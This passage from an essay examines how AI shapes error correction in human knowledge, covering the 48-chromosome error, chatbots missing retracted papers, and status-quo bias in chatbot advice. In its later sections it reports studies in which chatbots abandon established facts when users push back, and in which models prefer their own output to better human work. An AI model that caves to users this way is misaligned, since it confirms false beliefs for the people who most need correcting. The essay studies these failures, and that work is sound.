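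Outside mathematics, checking often takes the most work. An AI can suggest that a factory is polluting a village's wells, but somebody has to take samples or install a sensor. It can interview witnesses to a riot by telephone, but someone must have been there and be willing to talk. It can propose a drug in an afternoon, but doctors may need years to learn what the drug does to patients. AI weather models make good forecasts, but they learn from measurements that weather services take and pay for. The free-riding models still apply to such matters, because γ can stay near zero until someone collects the evidence, and δ is often high, since wells, prices and diseases change.

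One encouraging sign in the Stack Overflow data is that questions about rarer programming languages fell less than questions about common ones, so people kept sharing more where AI had less to copy from. If the same is true of wells and prices, people will go on investigating what an AI doesn't know. But a programmer quickly finds out when an answer doesn't work, whereas a villager who reads an outdated report that the water is clean may have no reason to test it.

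### How much effort depends on accuracy

Measuring how strongly learning effort responds to the accuracy of AI would settle much of this. Kallel and El Louadi define this response as the percentage by which people cut their effort when AI accuracy rises by 1%. None of the studies above measures it. The Stack Overflow studies compare periods before and after ChatGPT's release, but nobody knows how accurate programmers thought ChatGPT was or how many of the missing posts represent work that people stopped doing. The trials with students varied the kind of help they received and mostly recorded scores rather than effort.

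A trial could give similar people assistants that differ only in how many questions they can answer correctly, with the weaker ones admitting when they don't know. Suppose that students whose assistant can answer 60% of their questions study alone for 10 hours a week, and students whose assistant can answer 90% study alone for 8. To compare this difference with the threshold in the collapse model, researchers would also need to know how much the better assistant reduced the reward for studying. If it halved the reward, the elasticity of effort with respect to reward would be about 0.3, far below the critical value of 4. At an elasticity of 4, students with the better assistant would study alone for less than 40 minutes a week.

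An average could still hide the most important response. Kallel and El Louadi point out that people can work a little less on each problem or give up a whole kind of work, and they expect giving up to matter more for collapse. A trial of a few months would mostly detect people working less on each problem. Decisions about whether to train as a mathematician, edit an encyclopedia or learn to test water take years to show up, and by then the AI's accuracy will have changed too.

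## Are errors corrected faster or slower?

When people learn from an AI, a false belief disappears only after someone notices the error, the source (such as a textbook or journal) is corrected, the AI's answer changes, and the people who learned the old answer revise their beliefs. Each step adds a delay, so speeding up one helps little if another takes decades.

### Forty-eight chromosomes

Human cells normally have 46 chromosomes, the structures that carry genes, but from the 1920s until 1956 biologists taught that they have 48. *A History of the Discovery of Random X Chromosome Inactivation* (Balderman and Lichtman, 2011) traces the number to Hans de Winiwarter, a Belgian gynaecologist who in 1912 counted 47 in testes and probably 48 in ovaries. In the early 1920s the American biologist Theophilus Painter wrote that in his clearest cells "only 46 chromosomes have been found", but he wavered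 between the two numbers and settled on 48. At least 40 studies supported that count over the next 33 years, according to *History and evolution of cytogenetics* (Ferguson-Smith, 2015).

A good photograph was enough to see that humans have 46 chromosomes, not 48. In 1952 the cell biologist Tao-Chiuh Hsu discovered by accident that washing cells in a dilute salt solution spreads the chromosomes apart, which makes them much easier to count. He still counted 48 in 91 of 124 spleen cells, and 46 in only 11. A year later, a genetics book printed one of his photographs, which shows 46 on close inspection.

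Other researchers did count 46 and assumed they had made a mistake. Tjio and Levan (1956), in *The Chromosome Number of Man*, mention a team that had repeatedly counted 46 chromosomes in liver cells and suspended its study because it couldn't find all 48. Albert Levan had once seen a cell with 48 and taken that for the normal number. He and Joe Hin Tjio then improved Hsu's method and found 46 in 261 of 265 lung cells from four embryos. Even so, they didn't want to generalise until someone had checked the cells that produce sperm. Two British researchers did so within the year, and Hsu published his own correction in 1957.

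The earlier researchers had some reason to defer to the accepted count of 48. Cells often lose chromosomes during preparation, so a low count can mean that the cell was damaged. Tjio and Levan also disregarded low counts from cells that seemed damaged. A researcher who was sure of 48 could dismiss a count of 46 for the same reason, and then no number of such counts would cast doubt on the accepted figure.

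The 40 confirmations were therefore far from independent. Counting the studies that supported the consensus would have helped with stomach ulcers, but with chromosomes it would have given false reassurance. Checking what the clearest cells showed would have been better.

Scientists took more than thirty years to notice the error and about one year to correct the scientific literature. An AI that updated every textbook overnight would have saved very little time, but one that read Russian research might have saved more. Ferguson-Smith notes that researchers in Russia had introduced the salt-solution treatment in 1934, 18 years before its use in the West, but that poor communication and Stalin's purge of geneticists held back the field.

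### Who notices the error?

AI speeds up error detection most where a computer can test the claim, as with proofs and much software. For other claims, AI can still read far more than any human reviewer, but telling real errors from false alarms is difficult.

Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, asked three open-weight models whether articles from eight journals contained clear errors in their research methods. Google's Gemma 3 answered yes for at least 97% of the articles in every journal, and OpenAI's GPT OSS for 58% to 95%, depending on the journal. When Thelwall checked 30 articles, he found the alleged error plausible in two, but both were too complex for him to be sure. A check that flags almost every article doesn't help an editor find the flawed ones. The best models are now much more capable, so they may be more selective.

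However, newer models have a different weakness as judges. In November 2026 the research group Epoch AI published *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, which tested six recent models on tasks from the group's own work. The models preferred their own output to better work by people. If that preference extends to factual claims, a model will be a poor judge of human corrections to its own mistakes.

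### Does the source change?

After someone notices an error, an editor, committee or official has to decide whether to change the textbook, guideline or policy. If they ask a chatbot for advice, its answer may depend on what is already in place.

Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović of the University of Waterloo tested this in *Large language models exhibit status quo bias in climate-relevant advice* (2026). ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) describes one pair of their prompts. In the first, a political staffer asks whether to make wind turbines pause while birds migrate, which would reduce the emissions they save by 1%, and the chatbot advises against it. In the second, the pause is already policy and the staffer asks whether to repeal it, and the same chatbot advises keeping it.

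The researchers wrote 24 scenarios of this kind. They raised the cost from 1% to 100% in one-point steps, and at each step presented the policy both as a new plan and as one already in force. That made 4,800 prompts for each of six chatbots. On average, the chatbots backed a policy about 70% of the time when it was already in force and about 34% of the time when it was new. So in at least 36% of the matched pairs, a chatbot supported the policy only when it was already in place. Differences between chatbots accounted for only 6.2% of the variation in answers, so asking another chatbot would rarely help. Two newer models from 2026 showed the same pattern.

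Some preference for existing policies is sensible, because change has costs and an existing policy has usually survived some scrutiny. In the University of Waterloo's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026), Wynes says that favouring the status quo might be very good for "proven medical advice". That is true as long as the advice really is proven, but doctors can be wrong about this, as most would have been about their treatment for ulcers in 1975.

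The study is limited evidence about factual errors because its policy dilemmas have no correct answer, and advice about recipes and home heating showed no strong sign of the bias. A tendency to answer "no" could also explain part of the result. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* describes research in which models leaned towards "no" even when "yes" was the better answer to an equivalent question. In the wind-turbine example, the chatbot answers "no" to both questions. Whatever the cause, someone who wants to replace an old guideline gets less support than she would if her version were already in place.

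Chatbots' advice can also lag behind what people already do. When asked about cars, chatbots recommended electric ones more often to users who said they lived in Norway, where most new cars are electric, than to users in Canada. But for both countries, they recommended electric cars less often than people were already buying them.

### When does the AI's answer change?

Retracted papers, which journals have withdrawn after publication, are useful for measuring how long AI repeats an error because retraction dates are public. Thelwall gave his three models the titles and abstracts of 161 well-known papers and asked whether each had been retracted. The models recognised only 12–18% of the retractions, though all dated from before October 2023, at least nine months before the models' training text ended.

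The three models also tended to miss the same retractions. All three failed to recognise 125 of the 161, compared with about 98 if their errors had been independent. Someone who consulted all three would therefore have received no warning for 78% of the papers.

The models seldom mistook valid articles for retracted ones. GPT OSS and Gemma 3 did so about 0.11% of the time. But valid papers are so much more common than retracted ones that the models' warnings would still be unreliable. If one paper in a thousand has been retracted and a model recognises 17% of those, then among 100,000 papers it would correctly flag 17 and wrongly flag about 110. Only about one warning in eight would be right.

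Thelwall's wording may have made the models look worse than they are. He told them to answer from the title and abstract, and many replied that the text they had didn't mention a retraction. Some may have had information about the retraction that they didn't use. In an earlier test that was closer to ordinary use, he and his colleagues asked ChatGPT to assess retracted or seriously questioned papers. Their prompt didn't mention retractions, because a normal user wouldn't. None of ChatGPT's 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction or a serious concern, according to The Scientist's *ChatGPT Fails to Flag Retracted and Problematic Articles*, and it rated most of the papers highly.

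A model can also answer correctly because it hasn't found the mistaken source. *AI misuse of retracted literature* reports a test with one question about each of 93 retracted papers on stem cells. ChatGPT-4o based 74 of its answers on retracted papers, Grok 3 based 53 on them, and DeepSeek only one. But ChatGPT was the best at identifying which paper a question came from, so DeepSeek may have avoided the retracted papers because it didn't find them.

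Web search could cut the delay from months to days by letting a chatbot read the retraction notice. In *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* (2026), Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues tested nine freely available tools on 15 retracted papers between June and September 2025. For each paper, they asked for an overview of the topic, a list of relevant articles and a summary of the paper, then asked whether it had been retracted and why. They asked every question twice.

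| Tool | Papers with all five answers right | Papers it included in overviews without a warning | Ratings that changed on repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | 8 of 15 | 3 of 15 | 7% |
| Claude | 7 of 15 | 6 of 15 | 16% |
| ChatGPT 4 | 6 of 15 | 3 of 15 | 3% |
| Gemini | 6 of 15 | 3 of 15 | 16% |
| Perplexity | 5 of 15 | 6 of 15 | 23% |
| Microsoft Copilot | 4 of 15 | 2 of 15 | 11% |
| Consensus | 0 of 15 | 6 of 15 | 25% |
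| ScienceOS | 0 of 15 | 6 of 15 | 11% |
| SciSpace | 0 of 15 | 8 of 15 | 9% |

A tool got credit for a paper only if all five of its answers were right, and the researchers counted vague words such as "controversial" as wrong. A tool that scored zero may therefore still have recognised some retractions. The second column is more worrying for most users, who ask about a topic rather than a particular paper.

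Surprisingly, the three tools designed for research (the bottom three rows) did worst. Labenbacher and colleagues suggest that several of them rely on databases that aren't regularly updated with new retractions. *MIT Technology Review* had found something similar in June 2025 (the AI Incident Database reproduces the article). In answers to questions based on 21 retracted papers, Consensus cited 18, Ai2 ScholarQA 17, Perplexity 11 and Elicit 5. None of the tools mentioned a retraction. Consensus has since added retraction data from publishers and from Retraction Watch, which keeps a database of withdrawn papers.

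Asking a chatbot isn't a safe way to screen a reading list for retracted papers. Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* describes a test of 21 chatbots on a list of 132 publications. The chatbots identified retracted papers unreliably and gave different results for the same prompt.

Most of these tests used models from 2025, and today's models may well do better. But the ability to search doesn't remove the delay by itself, because the chatbot also has to check for retractions without being asked.

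### Do learners revise their beliefs?

Correcting a chatbot helps the people it misinformed only if they ask again and accept the new answer. Those people are also the most likely to argue with it. A study by UNESCO and University College London found that users can quickly persuade popular AI models to abandon established scientific facts, according to BusinessGreen's *'Sycophantic by design'* (2026). Euronews' *Can you trust AI on climate?* (2026) also reports that chatbots give in when users push back on their answers to climate questions.

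A chatbot that gives in when users object could be least reliable for the people who most need the correction. Suppose it correctly tells everyone that searing meat doesn't seal in the juices. If 40% of the cooks who believe the myth object, and the chatbot then agrees with half of those, it confirms the error for a fifth of the mistaken cooks. It would still score 100% on a test that included the question but no objections to the answer.

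Users could check AI answers by opening the sources, but few do. Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. When Google showed them an AI summary, they clicked on a link in it in only 1% of visits. Thelwall cites research finding that scholars and students who used language models did not always check the answers against the source. People can look elsewhere, and many questions aren't worth checking, so a low click rate doesn't prove that nobody checks. But someone who never opens a paper's page won't see the retraction notice on it.

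People may also not realise that they have something to revise. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2025) reports experiments with 1,401 people. Those who interacted with a biased AI became more biased, and the effect was larger than when they interacted with other people. They often didn't know how much the AI had influenced them. The tasks were judgements such as whether a group of faces looked happy or sad, so the result may not carry over to facts. If it does, people who think they reached their views by themselves will keep some of the AI's bias after the AI is fixed.

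If an AI company stores conversations, it could find the users who received a wrong answer and send them the right one, which a textbook publisher can't do for its readers. This would require searching private conversations, and someone would have to decide which errors to correct this way.

### Which remedies address which stage?

The proposed remedies work at different stages, and some that help at one stage do harm at another.

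| Remedy | Where it should help | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Links to sources | Users notice errors and revise beliefs | In use, but people rarely open the links |
| Web search and retraction data | The AI's answer changes sooner | Tests in 2025 found many missed retractions |
| Slower retraining | Fewer errors return to the AI through its users | Mathematical models only |
| Specialised local systems | People with local knowledge influence the answer | Mathematical models; research tools did poorly on retractions |
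| Dissenting answers | Somebody questions an accepted belief | Little direct evidence on correcting errors |
| Developers' written rules | The AI doesn't give in, and users think for themselves | Tests of how models behave, not of what users later believe |

Links can help correct errors even if few people open them, because one reader who checks a source and reports a mistake can get it corrected for everybody. But at a click rate of 1%, links can't do much for learners' own beliefs. A warning in the answer itself would reach more people.

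In the model in which an AI averages everyone's beliefs, slow updating stops the AI from feeding distortions back to its users, but it also delays corrections. If a source corrects an error and the AI keeps 90% of its old answer in each round of training, it will move only about halfway to the right answer in seven rounds and 90% of the way in 22. An AI that keeps only 10% of its old answer gets 90% of the way in one round.

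*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* uses a similar equation for an assistant that learns its user's values:

next M = (1 − λ) × M + λ × V

If a user's values move steadily in one direction, the assistant's picture of them trails by 1/λ rounds, where λ is how fast the assistant learns. When λ is 0.1, the delay is ten rounds. The paper therefore favours assistants that adapt. It deals with values in simulated populations, so it isn't direct evidence about facts, but the delay would be the same for a fact that kept changing, such as a price. A sensible compromise might be for an AI to update quickly on new measurements and retraction notices, and slowly on what people merely repeat.

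Specialised local systems can help when the people who know a subject have the most influence on the answer. But the test by Labenbacher and colleagues suggests that a specialised system can be worse than a general chatbot that searches the web if its owner doesn't keep its data current. The research tools in that test specialise in a task, though, and don't serve a particular community. A small organisation may find it hard to afford to keep its system's data current.

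Dissenting answers could speed up the stage that took longest in correcting the chromosome count. A chatbot in 1950 could have said that the accepted number was 48 but that Painter's clearest cells had shown 46. A student might then have counted the chromosomes in Hsu's photograph when it appeared. But most dissent is wrong. If the accepted answer is false on one question in 50 and a chatbot gives equal space to a rival answer every time, it promotes a false rival on the other 49. On climate science, that would do more harm than good. It would be safer for the chatbot to report specific evidence that doesn't fit the accepted answer and say how strong it is. Wynes suggests that users ask a chatbot to make the case for doing something new. This is easy, but it depends on users already suspecting a bias.

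Developers have also written rules on how their models should treat users' thinking. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude models should encourage independent thinking over reliance on Claude and be wary of promoting their own views. OpenAI's Model Spec says that models shouldn't flatter users, and that the facts in an answer to an objective question shouldn't depend on how the user phrases it. The study by UNESCO and University College London suggests that popular models don't reliably meet that standard when users argue with them. Encouraging independent thinking can also conflict with keeping facts consistent, because a model that tries hard to respect a user's own conclusions may stop defending a fact too early.

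Audits can show whether models follow such rules, but not whether the rules help people give up false beliefs. Researchers could use retractions to find out. They could pick a few hundred papers on the day their journals retract them and ask several chatbots the same questions about them every week, sometimes adding an objection from the user. They could also give some users a version that warns about retractions unprompted, and question everyone again months later. That would show how long each of the last two stages takes. To study noticing, they would have to start with errors that nobody has found yet, perhaps by planting false claims in a closed collection of documents and recording who spots them first, with and without an AI's help.
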